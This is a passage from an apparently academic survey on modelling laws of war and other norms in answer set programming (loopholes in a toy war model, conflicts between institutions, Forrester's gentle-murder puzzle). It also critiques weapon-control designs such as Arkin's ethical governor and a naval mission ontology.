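Hopton's most elaborate example is an auction that should restart from exactly its original state when two bidders tie. The query looks for any fluent that is missing or left over. The same check is useful for a truce, which should also restore the original state. In the war model it usually does, but a truce declared after a provocation and before any war leaves the obligation in place. This happens in ten of the 125 traces, the simplest of which begin with provoke, declaretruce. It changes no verdict, but the drafters of a real treaty would want to know about it.

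### What the search finds in the war model

| Three-event traces in which | Number |
|---|---|
| anything at all happens | 125 |
| nobody shoots | 64 |
| no murder happens | 65 |
| somebody fires a permitted shot | 1 |
| the missed obligation and the missing permission both generate the same murder | 11 |
| the missed obligation alone generates a murder | 0 |
| viol(murder) happens | 0 |

Of the 65 traces without murder, 64 contain no shooting. The other is startwar, callup, shoot. It is compliant throughout and contains no provocation, so a country can lawfully kill its neighbour's citizens by declaring war for no reason, calling somebody up and opening fire. No shorter route exists, because shooting needs a call-up and an effective call-up needs a war.

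Whether this is a loophole depends on what the two countries intended. Their English rules specify what a provoked country must do before it shoots, but never forbid an unprovoked country from shooting. The search reveals this gap, whereas anyone reading the rules would probably assume that an unprovoked country may not shoot at all.

The rows about the obligation confirm by enumeration that it never decides which shots are murder.

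In the last row, the search for viol(murder) finds nothing because perm(murder) never ends. A tester could easily misread this as proof that nobody commits a forbidden murder. The printed program also omits the line declaring viol(murder) as an event, which the general rule for violations requires, so the search would find nothing even if the permission were withdrawn. Before relying on an empty result, a tester should check that the event can happen, for instance by changing the rules so that it ought to appear.

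Small errors in the initial state also change the results. The printed initial state omits permission to declare a truce, which reduces the number of compliant traces from 65 to 28. This excludes every trace containing a truce, including those in which two peaceful countries merely confirm that they are at peace, but still permits the route through an unprovoked war.

### Two attempts to close the loophole

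The obvious fix is to permit a war only after a provocation. The modeller removes perm(startwar) from the initial state and adds a rule that provoke grants that permission. The trace startwar, callup, shoot now generates viol(startwar) at its first step. The war still begins, so the call-up takes effect and the shot is not murder. This matches the law, which treats starting a war separately from fighting in it.

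A search over three events now finds 36 compliant traces, none of which contains a shot, so a tester who stopped there would report success. With four events there are 625 traces, and exactly one compliant trace contains a shot: provoke, startwar, callup, shoot. Because the model does not record who provoked whom, this trace could describe a country responding to a provocation as the rules demand. It could also describe an aggressor that provokes its neighbour, uses that provocation to declare war, and then conscripts and shoots without violating any rule.

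Forbidding provocation as well does not help. Every provocation would then generate a violation, and every permitted war would have to follow a provocation, so no compliant trace could contain a war. A victim that defended itself would appear only in traces marked as violations, with nothing to show that the other side was at fault.

So the second repair has to name the participants. InstAL's *Guide* shows the pattern in a model of public tenders, where each event carries the agent who performs it, and submitting a bid counts as a valid submission only if that agent has the role of bidder. The guide also uses fluents that the program recalculates from the current state at every step, in that case to flag an agent who is both bidder and evaluator. In the same style, a war model could contain rules like these:

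```
provoke(X, Y) initiates perm(startwar(Y, X));
lawfultarget(A, B) when fighting(A), fighting(B), enemies(A, B);
shoot(A, B) generates murder(A, B) if not lawfultarget(A, B);
```

Here `fighting(A)` begins when A's own country calls him up and ends if he surrenders, and `enemies(A, B)` holds while their countries are at war. The modeller would declare murder as a violation event, so it needs no separate grant of power. Only the provoked country gains permission to start the war. Shooting a prisoner or an unconscripted neighbour is murder, so the model can now express a simple form of distinction. A soldier called up in peacetime may fight when war comes, as the English rule intended.

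In this sketch, the permission to start a war never lapses, so one provocation allows any number of later wars. A search would find the sequence provoke, startwar, declaretruce, startwar among the compliant traces. The modeller could fix this by ending the permission at the truce. But no rule of this kind can settle what counts as a provocation, which is what real governments would disagree about.

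### Learning a repair from examples

A modeller who finds a loophole has to devise the missing rule, and adding it may open another loophole. Corapi and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, automated part of this work. The designer writes use cases, each giving a sequence of events and its intended outcome. A learning program, which also runs on ASP, then looks for new rules, or changes to existing ones, that produce the intended outcome in every use case. The designer checks the proposed rules and, if they are wrong, adds more use cases and runs the program again.

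For the war model, the first use case might be startwar, callup, shoot, with a violation as the intended outcome. The learner could satisfy it by deleting the permission to start wars, which would outlaw every war. A second use case, provoke, startwar, callup, shoot, with no violation as the intended outcome, rules that out and points towards the first repair. The learner would go no further, because neither use case specifies who did the provoking. As long as the events carry no names, the designer cannot write a use case that exposes this problem, since the aggressor's trace and the victim's trace are the same sequence of four events. The learner can save the designer some drafting, but somebody still has to notice that the event vocabulary cannot express who did what.

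### The same search for another norm language

The method also works with notations other than the Bath group's. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, applied it to eFLINT, a language in which researchers have written data-sharing agreements and parts of the European Union's data protection regulation. The existing eFLINT interpreter reported violations in a scenario that the user supplied. Esterhuyse and colleagues translated eFLINT into the input of Clingo, a modern ASP solver, which can also search for scenarios that the user has not supplied.

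Esterhuyse and colleagues give an example of a search that is close to the question about war. Their specification requires anyone who accesses a dataset to notify its controllers within ten time steps, and the solver looks for a scenario in which somebody takes only permitted actions and still violates a duty. With up to 1,000 states to work with, it found none, because nothing in the model made time pass and so no deadline could arrive. When they added a rule that advanced the clock with each state, the solver found counterexamples, including one in which Dan looks at the X-rays and fails to tell Amy in time. The first result was uninformative for the same sort of reason as the search for viol(murder). A rule of war that required a commander to report civilian deaths within ten days would also pass such a test if the modeller left out the passage of time.

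The translation also exposed a fault in the older interpreter. In the same example, an administrator controls any dataset that has no other controller. The interpreter checked that no other controller existed, gave the administrator control, and did not check again when Amy took control, so both had control. Renaming the type "user" to "agent" reversed the outcome, because the names affected the order in which the interpreter applied the rules. Such a fault would be serious in a model of war, where every violation for lack of permission depends on something being absent. Under the answer set definition, the order of the rules does not affect the result.

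Esterhuyse and colleagues compared the two interpreters on 108 test cases drawn from 43 specifications. The interpreters agreed except where a rule depended on the absence of something, as the researchers expected. The comparison covered only how the interpreters check given scenarios. The paper does not evaluate the search, so its evidence for the search is the worked example.

### Horizons, growth and the agent's own choices

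Every search has a horizon, the number of events the tester allows. The first repair of the war model passed at three events and failed at four. De Vos and Padget suggest varying the time frame until the tester has obtained all the states of a protocol, and for a small model this can turn a bounded search into a full proof. If allowing one more event produces no new states, longer traces won't produce any either. In the original war model, every reachable situation is at most two events from the start, so three events are enough to show whether a particular act can ever occur in a particular situation. In a model with hundreds of fluents, the tester may never reach that point, and a search that finds no route then shows only that no short route exists.

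The number of traces grows quickly with the horizon. The war model has nearly ten million traces of ten events and about 95 trillion of twenty. Naming people makes the number grow faster. With two countries and two citizens in each, the second repair has 25 observable events, compared with five in the original: twelve possible shots, four call-ups, four surrenders, two provocations, two declarations of war and a truce. The shortest compliant route to a shot now takes five events, because both the shooter and the target must have been called up, and there are again nearly ten million traces of that length. A solver can rule out a whole group of traces as soon as a constraint fails, rather than listing them one by one, and it can stop at the first example if the tester needs only one. To show that no example exists, however, it has to exclude every trace.

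The counts are also not probabilities. One trace in 125 contains a permitted shot, but an agent will not necessarily find it once in 125 attempts, because the choice rule offers all five events at every step regardless of what an agent wants. An agent with no interest in shooting may never take the route, while one that wants to shoot without breaking a rule could take it every time. Hopton proposes that agents inside an institution use InstQL to plan their own actions, searching for event sequences that lead to their goals or away from states they wish to avoid. An agent that did this with a lawful shot as its goal would run the same query as the tester and find the same sequence of startwar, callup, shoot.

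## Layered and conflicting rules

A soldier at a checkpoint has to follow his commander's orders, his country's criminal law and the laws of war at the same time, and one shot can obey an order while breaking a law. The small war model cannot represent this because it has one set of rules and one fluent for permission to shoot. If a modeller added the laws of war to that set, an order that switched perm(shoot) on would erase a ban those laws had created. Each set of rules needs its own state, and the modeller has to decide how far one set may affect another.

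### Joining institutions

Cliffe and colleagues write a multi-institution as a sequence $M = \langle I_1, \ldots, I_n \rangle$, in which every institution keeps its own events, rules and fluents. One institution can generate an event in another, or start or end a fluent there, but only if the receiving institution's state contains the matching power:

- pow(j, e): institution j can generate the event e here;
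- inipow(j, f) and termpow(j, f): institution j can start, or end, the fluent f here.

A foreign court's arrest warrant leads to an arrest only where national law gives it that effect. One institution's powers over another's fluents cover facts about the situation, such as "at war", but not permissions or obligations. To release somebody from a duty in another institution, a modeller therefore has to send that institution an event and write a rule there that ends the duty when the event arrives.

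The worked example extends the loan institution, in which a borrower who leaves without paying triggers the violation nonpay and nothing further happens. A query for loans that nobody ever settles returned one trace, borrow followed by leave. Cliffe and colleagues then add an enforcement institution and connect the two:

| Event in the loan institution | Event it generates in the enforcement institution | Result there |
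|---|---|---|
| borrow | submitContract, which generates acceptContract | the contract is valid, and the loan institution gains the powers to report a breach and to dissolve the contract |
| nonpay | contractViolation | the enforcer may fine the borrower, and must apply the sanction before the contract dissolves, or else the violation badGov follows |
| payback | dissolveContract | the contract and its powers end |

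In the other direction, a fine counts as repayment in the loan institution. The same query on the joined model returned no results, so every loan within the search length ended in repayment.

This result depends on somebody imposing the fine, and no rule can make the enforcer act. The first query returned only one trace, which suggests that the search left out events that change nothing. Otherwise it would also have returned traces in which the borrower asks for a second loan and leaves the first unpaid. Once the borrower has left, the fine is the only event in the joined model that still changes anything, so the restricted search always reaches it, whereas a real court may never impose it.

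The state diagram of the joined model also shows that when the enforcer fines the absent borrower, as the rules require, the model still records badGov, the violation for failing to punish him. The fine counts as repayment, which dissolves the contract, and the dissolution is the deadline for the sanction, so all three events happen at the same instant. Under the formal definition, a deadline that arrives while an obligation holds generates a violation even if the required act occurs at that moment. The query covered only unpaid loans, so it could not reveal this. An enforcer who fines a borrower before any default also breaks a rule, but the fine still settles the debt because he has the power to impose it, even though he lacks permission.

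### A soldier between an order and the law

The following example is invented, and its results were worked out by hand from the rules. An army and the laws of war are two institutions that observe the same events. In the army, the event order creates obl(fire, nightfall, disobedience), which requires a soldier to fire on a bridge before nightfall. In the laws of war, the event crowd occurs when civilians gather on the bridge, and it ends perm(fire), the permission to fire. The event disperse restores that permission.

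| Trace | Violation in the army | Violation under the laws of war |
|---|---|---|
| order, fire | none | none |
| order, crowd, fire | none | viol(fire) |
| order, crowd, nightfall | disobedience | none |
| order, crowd, disperse, fire | none | none |

Once the crowd has gathered, the soldier can avoid a violation only if the civilians leave before nightfall, which he does not control. Joining the institutions can help him. Suppose the event `crowd` in the laws of war generates the event `withdraw` in the army, and `withdraw` ends the obligation. If the army's state contains `pow(law, withdraw)`, the soldier can wait for nightfall without breaking any rule. If the army has not granted that power, `withdraw` has no effect, and he will still break a rule unless the civilians leave in time.

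The repair also fails if the crowd gathers before the commander gives the order. The withdrawal then happens when there is nothing to withdraw, and the later order creates an obligation that no rule cancels. To fix this, the modeller can give the laws of war the power to start and end a fluent in the army, unlawfultarget, and let an order create an obligation only while that fluent is false. The army needs both links because the fluent doesn't cancel obligations from orders given before the crowd gathers.

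### Finding conflicts by machine

Li's doctoral thesis from the Bath group, *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (2014), automates the search for such cases. Li calls a conflict weak when two institutions share a fluent that is true in one and false in the other. A conflict is strong when one institution obliges an act that another does not permit, as with the soldier at the bridge. A person in a weak conflict over a permission can satisfy both institutions by not acting, but in a strong conflict he can satisfy both only if something changes before the deadline.

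Leaving out the conditions that declare types, the test for weak conflicts takes three lines of ASP:

```
conflict(X,Y,I,F) :- holdsat(F,X,I), not holdsat(F,Y,I).
conflict :- conflict(X,Y,I,F).
:- not conflict.
```

The last line discards every trace without a conflict, and a similar rule does the same for strong conflicts. If no answer set remains under either rule, the institutions have no conflicts in traces up to the chosen length.

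Li's worked case is about conscription and war in a feudal country. The Castle conscripts every male over sixteen, while its Lord and the Realm above him exempt any male who is an only son. The Realm permits a castle to go to war whenever the king demands it, but the Lord permits it only if the castle is under attack. Li tested two traces. In the first, Bob and Tom register as citizens and the exemption policy is then applied to both, but Tom is an only son and Bob is not. In the second, the king tells an eastern and a western castle to fight, and only the eastern one is under attack.

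The program found that the Castle still obliged Tom to serve when neither the Lord nor the Realm permitted it. This makes two strong conflicts, as well as two weak ones over the permission. The program also found a weak conflict between the Lord and the Realm over the western castle. When that castle went to war, it violated the Lord's rules but not the Realm's.

Tom's dilemma comes from how the exemption is written. The formal rule ends his permission to serve along with his obligation, so he may not serve even as a volunteer. If the rule ended only the obligation, he could serve and satisfy all three authorities. A tester who finds a strong conflict should check for such a drafting choice before concluding that two laws are incompatible.

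### The smallest revision

To remove a conflict, Li first ranks the institutions in a strict order. The program leaves the higher institution alone and revises the lower one, by adding a condition to a rule or deleting one. By default, each edit adds one to a revision's score. The program tries revisions with a score of one, then two, and so on until one removes the conflicts. When an institution must be revised in one conflict but kept fixed in another, the program works in rounds.

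The feudal case takes two rounds. The Castle ranks lowest, so its rules on permission and obligation to serve no longer apply to only sons. The Lord ranks below the Realm, so his rule no longer requires the castle to be under attack. Afterwards the western castle may go to war whenever the king demands it.

This last change is a bad result for anyone who wanted to limit war, because it deleted the only rule against an unprovoked war. The program made this change because it was the smallest one that would bring the Lord's rules into line with the king's. Adding the Lord's condition to the king's rule would also have ended the disagreement, but the ranking excluded that. The conflict did not need a repair, because the king's rule, as Li formalises it, creates only a permission. The western castle could have stayed at home without breaking any rule. Armies often give their soldiers rules of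 engagement stricter than the laws of war. Each extra restriction would appear as a weak conflict, and a program that ranked the laws of war above the rules of engagement could remove the conflict by loosening the rules of engagement.

Repairing the Castle's rules appears to create a new conflict. In Li's state diagram, the Lord and the Realm also oblige Tom to serve from his registration until they apply the exemption. The Castle's revised rules never permit him to serve, so during that interval the Castle forbids the service that his two higher authorities require. The learning program only has to remove the conflicts on its list, which does not rule out new ones, although Li argues that revisions introduce none. Anyone using such a tool should run the detection again on the revised rules.

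Li notes that the program can always terminate because, in the extreme case, it can delete every rule that changes the state, so that no norm ever arises and nothing can conflict. Larger rule sets also give the program far more to search through. The bound on the number of candidate rules contains the factor $(2|F|)^{d-1}$, where $|F|$ is the number of fluents and $d$ is the number of conditions in a rule. With ten fluents and four conditions, this factor is 8,000, not counting the choices of which event triggers the rule and what the rule does.

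### Rules about other rules

Ranking institutions determines which one has to give way, but it doesn't give the higher institution rules about what the lower one may require. *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (King, Li and colleagues, 2015) adds such rules by arranging institutions in tiers. The first tier imposes norms on agents, the second imposes norms on the first tier's norms, and further tiers can follow.

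The framework has two kinds of norm. With obl(a, d), a must happen or hold before d, and with pro(a, d), it must not. Whatever is not prohibited is permitted, which is the opposite of the convention in the war model. Either a or d can itself be a norm, so a modeller can write, for example,

$$pro(obl(kill(prisoner), dawn), peace)$$

This means that until peace comes, nobody may impose an obligation to kill a prisoner before dawn. The laws of war contain a similar prohibition in Article 40 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors. Giving the order is a breach even if nobody obeys it.

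The computer works out the first tier's states from the observable events. It then passes the first tier's norms in force, and any violations of them, to the second tier as facts. The first tier is non-compliant on a trace if one of its norms causes a second-tier norm to be violated. ASP can check one trace or, as in the earlier searches, every trace up to a given length.

The case study in King and colleagues is a contract for photographing storm damage. The contract requires a photographer who receives a request to deliver a picture before leaving the area, and to reveal his location if asked. The second tier, his own service policy, allows the contract to oblige him to take the picture only after he has accepted the request, and prohibits it from obliging him to reveal his location when he is in a sensitive place.

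King and colleagues ran one trace of three events. The client requests a photograph in street A, the photographer moves on to street B, which is sensitive, and the client asks where the photographer is. The photographer breaks the contract by leaving street A without taking the picture. The contract breaks the policy twice, by obliging him to take a picture he had never agreed to take and then to reveal a sensitive location. The framework therefore assesses the person separately from the rule he broke. A similar case in war would be a soldier who disobeys an order that the commander had no right to give.

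The same kind of learning program that Li used then proposed that the duty to photograph begin when the photographer accepts the request, and that the duty to reveal his location apply only in places that are not sensitive. Both repairs are sensible, although the case is deliberately simple and assumes that a trusted third party can verify whether a place is sensitive.

King and colleagues acknowledge that a violation appears in their model only when the events of a trace bring the offending norm into force, whereas a state can breach a European directive simply by having the wrong law. This limit matters for standing orders. Suppose a commander issues a standing order to shoot anyone who surrenders, and nobody surrenders. If the model creates the obligation to shoot only when somebody surrenders, that trace contains no second-tier violation. A search of all traces would find a violation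 as long as the modeller had included surrender among the possible events.

King's later thesis deals with higher rules that use more abstract terms than the rules they govern. It uses counts-as rules to connect the two levels and applies them to the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Data Retention Directive and the Data Retention Regulations. Rules about war would need the same connection, since "treat prisoners humanely" does not directly specify hours of sleep or cell size.

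### Gentle murder

A state that starts an illegal war has already broken a rule, but its soldiers still have to spare civilians. Duties that apply once somebody has broken another duty are hard to express in logic. James Forrester published the best-known puzzle about them in 1984, in *Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan*, where Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently.

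In standard deontic logic, $Op$ ("it ought to be that $p$") means that $p$ is true in every ideal world. Let $m$ stand for "Smith murders Jones" and $g$ for "Smith murders Jones gently".

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones: $O\neg m$.
2. If he murders Jones, he ought to do so gently: $m \rightarrow Og$.
3. He does murder Jones: $m$.
4. From steps 2 and 3, he ought to murder Jones gently: $Og$.
5. A gentle murder is a murder, so $g \rightarrow m$ is true in every world.
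6. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory too. From steps 4 and 5, Smith ought to murder Jones: $Om$.
7. The logic does not allow $Om$ and $O\neg m$ together, so steps 1 and 6 contradict each other.

Each premise is reasonable, yet together they imply that the murder is obligatory. This contradicts the prohibition on murder, and anything follows from a contradiction. Rewriting the second premise as $O(m \rightarrow g)$ avoids the contradiction but makes the premise useless. Nobody murders anyone in an ideal world, so "if he murders, he does so gently" is automatically true there, and so is "if he murders, he does so cruelly".

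The same steps make an illegal war obligatory if we substitute an illegal war for murder, and an illegal war fought within the rules for gentle murder. The problem arises when a modeller writes a duty about the manner of fighting, such as using proportionate force, as a duty to fight in that manner. "Do not attack civilians" does not cause it, because an agent can obey that rule without fighting. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied to Forrester in 1985 that the duty concerns the gentleness of the killing and not the killing itself. A modeller can often apply this idea by making the required conduct a separate event. For example, "If you attack, warn the civilians" becomes a duty to warn, which does not imply an attack.

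Institutional models of the Bath kind avoid the contradiction because they do not derive one obligation from the logical consequences of another. In the repaired war model, the rules about shooting still apply after a forbidden startwar, but once that violation has happened, a search for compliant traces returns nothing. An agent that plans by such a search would have no reason to prefer an illegal war that spares civilians to one that does not.

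### Ranked penalties

Modern ASP solvers offer weak constraints, written with `:~`. An ordinary constraint eliminates an answer set, while a weak constraint only gives it a penalty. In `[1@2]`, the size of the penalty is 1 and its level is 2. The solver compares totals at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. Forrester's puzzle then takes four lines:

```
{murder}.
{gentle} :- murder.
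:~ murder. [1@2]
:~ murder, not gentle. [1@1]
```

Of the three answer sets, the one without a murder has no penalty, the one with a gentle murder has a penalty at level 2, and the one with a cruel murder has penalties at both levels. The answer set without a murder is therefore optimal. If we add `:- not murder.`, which makes the murder a settled fact, the one with the gentle murder becomes optimal. There is no contradiction, and the level 2 penalty still records that the murder was wrong.

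The order of the levels makes no difference in this puzzle, because a cruel murder incurs every penalty of a gentle one plus one more. The order does matter when someone can reduce one wrong by committing another. Suppose, in another invented case, that a state can invade its neighbour and then withdraw, fight on while sparing civilians, or massacre a town to make the enemy surrender at once. The invasion, the decision to fight on and the massacre each carry a penalty of 1.

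| Course of action | Massacre at the higher level | Invasion and fighting on at the higher level | All at one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| no invasion | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| invade and withdraw | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 | 1 |
| invade and fight on, sparing civilians | 0, then 2 | 2, then 0 | 2 |
| invade and massacre the town | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 2 |

Every ranking puts "no invasion" first and "withdraw" second. If the government has invaded and refuses to withdraw, the solver recommends fighting on under the first ranking and the massacre under the second, and it ranks the two equally under the third. The laws of war do not permit a massacre to shorten a war, so a modeller would have to choose the first ranking. But under that ranking no number of illegal invasions can outweigh a single massacre, so the solver would recommend starting any number of wars to prevent one massacre.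 Weights on a single level avoid this, but the modeller must then decide how many illegal invasions are as bad as one massacre, which the law does not specify.

Even the way a solver adds up penalties can mislead, because it counts identical penalties only once. With `:~ murder(X). [1@2]`, it applies a single penalty however many people are murdered. The modeller has to write `[1@2,X]` to apply a penalty for each victim.

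Another objection is that when the program takes the murder as given, the murder appears in every best answer set, so anyone who reads "true in all the best answer sets" as "obligatory" again reaches Forrester's conclusion that the murder is obligatory. The constraint should also describe something the agent can no longer change. A military planner who enters his own intention to invade as a fact will receive advice on how to invade decently, even though he could still call off the invasion.

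Ranked penalties would also settle the case of the soldier at the bridge without anybody rewriting the army's rules. With breaches of the laws of war at level 2 and disobedience at level 1, the best course after order and crowd is to let nightfall come without firing. However, the solver returns an answer even when every option is terrible, because a weak constraint never eliminates anything. If the only options in the program are two massacres, it selects the smaller one. A designer who wants a weapon to stop in such a case has to include stopping among the options, or use ordinary constraints for the acts it must never commit.

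## Weapon-control designs tried on scripted missions

Some engineers have designed weapons in which a rule can block a strike. They write parts of the laws of war in a form that a machine can apply, and some test the design on made-up missions. The designers decide in advance where a hospital stands and which people in the street are civilians, so the test shows only how the design applies the rules to those facts.

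### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, worked on a weapon-control design for the US Army Research Office between 2006 and 2009. *Communications of the ACM* reported a grant of $300,000 over three years. Arkin told the *New York Times* in 2008 that robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently do. The publisher of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* uses the remark to advertise the book.

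The project began with an online survey, which Arkin (2009) summarises for the Army in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. Fifty-six per cent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, whether in open warfare or covert operations. Two thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so these figures don't represent the public.

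Arkin's team then built the ethical governor, software that sits between the program that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. When the program proposes a strike, the governor allows it, changes the weapon or aim, or blocks it.

Every rule is a record that holds its type (prohibition or obligation), its legal origin, a description for human readers, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical condition. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, has the condition

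```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the prohibition applies. The design keeps the laws of war in a permanent store and the rules of engagement for each mission in a temporary one. Nobody can change the permanent store without two-key permission.

Before the governor considers any strike, humans must have authorised lethal force, established that military necessity exists and accepted responsibility. The procedure then has four steps:

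1. The robot's perception software assigns the target to a class, such as combatant, and states how certain it is. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. The governor checks every active prohibition. A single one that applies blocks the strike.
3. It checks the obligations. At least one must apply, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise the robot holds its fire and continues the mission.
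4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a way to destroy the target with an acceptable level of civilian harm. If it finds none, it blocks the strike.

The third step makes the governor stricter than the Bath war model, in which anyone may fire a permitted shot for any reason. It also makes some drafting errors safer than others. If the designers forget an obligation, the robot doesn't fire when they wanted it to, but if they forget the prohibition on attacking ambulances, the governor treats an ambulance like any other vehicle.

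The fourth step stands in for proportionality. Somebody rates the military necessity of each target from 1 to 5, and a table gives the most collateral damage that the rating allows:

| Military necessity | Highest level of collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | low |
| 3 or 4 | medium |
| 5 | high |

Arkin's team stress that these values are hypothetical, but the bottom row has a flaw that better numbers would not fix. "High" is the top category and has no upper limit, so no number of expected civilian deaths could stop a strike on a level 5 target unless a separate prohibition applied. The legal duty of proportionality makes no such exception for important targets.

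The governor starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release position that causes the least harm. It tries a less destructive weapon only if that harm exceeds the limit. In the team's made-up statistics for a small convoy, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90 per cent chance of success and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. The duty of precaution requires a commander to compare the two, though he might well prefer the bomb at those odds. The printed algorithm skips this comparison if the bomb is within the limit.

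### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, their own robot simulator, on a drone flying a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified. This was sensible, since they could only test whether the governor blocks unlawful attacks if the controller proposed some. They describe two missions in detail, both with targets of necessity level 2.

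In the first mission, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside a zone where the drone may attack, and the controller proposes a strike. The governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, which the drone is prohibited from attacking. The governor also reports the rule it applied to the drone's planning software, which gives a tester a record of the attempt.

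In the second mission, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement oblige the drone to attack it. The governor selects the GBU-12. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect, or the apartment building, because that damage would exceed the limit for a level 2 target. It finds a position that spares both buildings and authorises the strike, although the people in the taxi may die.

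Both results follow from the rules as the team wrote them, but the cemetery rule's logical condition doesn't match its legal description. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the condition forbids attacks on anything near it. The condition would protect a rocket launcher parked beside a museum, but not the same funeral in an open field. Someone also had to decide how close counts as "near". The convoy was close to the hospital, but that alone did not rule out an attack.

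Arkin's team wrote the rules, the missions and the weapon statistics, and also judged the outcomes. The final report declares all the project's goals complete and points to videos of the demonstrations, but gives no error rates or outside lawyer's verdict. The missions are best read as showing that the software could apply its rules in situations its designers had in mind. According to Communications of the ACM, it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

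The team also demonstrated a "responsibility advisor", which addresses who will be responsible for lethal force before a mission begins, and an "ethical adaptor", which uses a model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour after it acts wrongly. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner later argued in *Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2012) that robots in homes and elder care need similar safeguards.

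### Permission to kill without a duty to kill

A philosophical objection applies to the governor even if its rules are perfect and its sensors never fail. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law review article about autonomous weapons in general, points out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but don't require them to. A soldier may spare an enemy because he is young, or unarmed and bathing, or because the war is nearly over. The article treats this capacity to do better than the law requires as central to how war is regulated. It argues that a machine that only follows rules lacks this capacity, so it would make war worse even if it broke fewer rules than human soldiers do.

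In the convoy mission, the law would have let a human pilot hold his fire to spare the people in the taxi, though he might have had to answer to his commander. The governor has no such option, because it authorises the strike whenever an obligation applies, no prohibition applies and the expected harm is within the limit.

Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave better than soldiers answers many critics, since soldiers do commit war crimes out of fear and anger. It does not answer the objection about mercy, which applies even if the robot follows the law better. A better reply is that a commander can write mercy into the rules of engagement by leaving out obligations. With no obligation to attack retreating convoys, for instance, the robot would let them all go. But the commander has to anticipate the kind of case, whereas a soldier can respond to something nobody foresaw. How much this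 matters depends on how often soldiers spare people they may lawfully kill, compared with how often they kill people they may not. Neither the missions nor the survey provides evidence on that.

### Naval missions as graphs

Arkin's governor checks each strike as the controller proposes it, whereas a design from a group around the US Naval Postgraduate School checks the whole mission before the vehicle leaves. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues divide control of a robot into three levels modelled on a ship's crew. The lowest carries out commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees", the middle runs tasks such as searching an area, and the top does the work of a captain, including making most of the ethical decisions.

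A planner writes the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), as a graph of goals. Each goal has up to three exits, for success, for final failure, and for the case in which the vehicle recognises that carrying on would break an ethical constraint. Brutzman and colleagues illustrate the format with a mission to search an area and take a sample. A mission of that kind might look like this (the details are invented):

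| Goal | After success | After final failure | If a constraint is about to be broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| search the area | take a sample | return to base | ask the commander |
| take a sample | return to base | return to base | ask the commander |
| ask the commander | resume the search | return to base | return to base |

The separate exit for constraints is useful because a broken engine and divers in the water often need different responses. A planner can also use it to require a human decision before any lethal act.

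Software then translates the mission into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations from which a reasoning program can draw conclusions. The group first tried the logic language Prolog but rejected it because a query might never finish. Their Mission Execution Ontology uses the Web Ontology Language (OWL) instead. They say it lets a planner prove that the chosen vehicles are able to complete the goals, that no run of the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least some runs could achieve the goals. The last proof matters because a mission in which the vehicle can do nothing would also comply with every constraint. The group at first restricted loops in the graph to keep such proofs manageable. They now allow loops if a time limit guarantees that the mission ends, so the loop in the table above would need a time limit.

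The proof of compliance relies on someone entering a relation called `canIdentify`, which states that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a given constraint. If an engineer records that a submarine drone can identify hospital ships, the reasoner treats this as true and proves that the drone will turn away from them. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this ability. They also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities, so their design does not help a soldier caught between an order and the law.

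Brutzman and colleagues discuss two further problems with OWL. The first is that OWL treats whatever it cannot establish as unknown, whereas answer set programming (ASP) treats it as false. Suppose a rule requires every lethal goal to have an approving commander, and the planner names none. An ASP program can report that the approval is missing, but an OWL reasoner infers that some unnamed commander approved the goal and reports no error. The second problem is that OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing. If a rule permits one vehicle per goal and the planner assigns two, the reasoner may infer that they are a single vehicle with two names. The group is looking at SHACL, a language for checking that data are complete, as a way around both problems.

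The 2022 paper by Brutzman and colleagues draws on sea trials with two underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, and on a 2020 report by Brutzman, Blais and Wu about lifesaving and lethal naval scenarios. It explains what the ontology should be able to prove, but gives no trial results for the ethical checks and no count of faulty missions that the queries caught. The group claims "tested operational maturity", but the paper includes no outside assessment.

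### One strike through a targeting model

Neither design models in any detail the comparison that proportionality requires. Arkin's team reduce it to a small table, and the naval group leave the content of each constraint outside the model. A Dutch group of lawyers and computer scientists express the comparison as a formula. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) identifies the legal tests that belong to each step NATO commanders go through before an attack. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) turns those tests into modules of a hypothetical targeting system.

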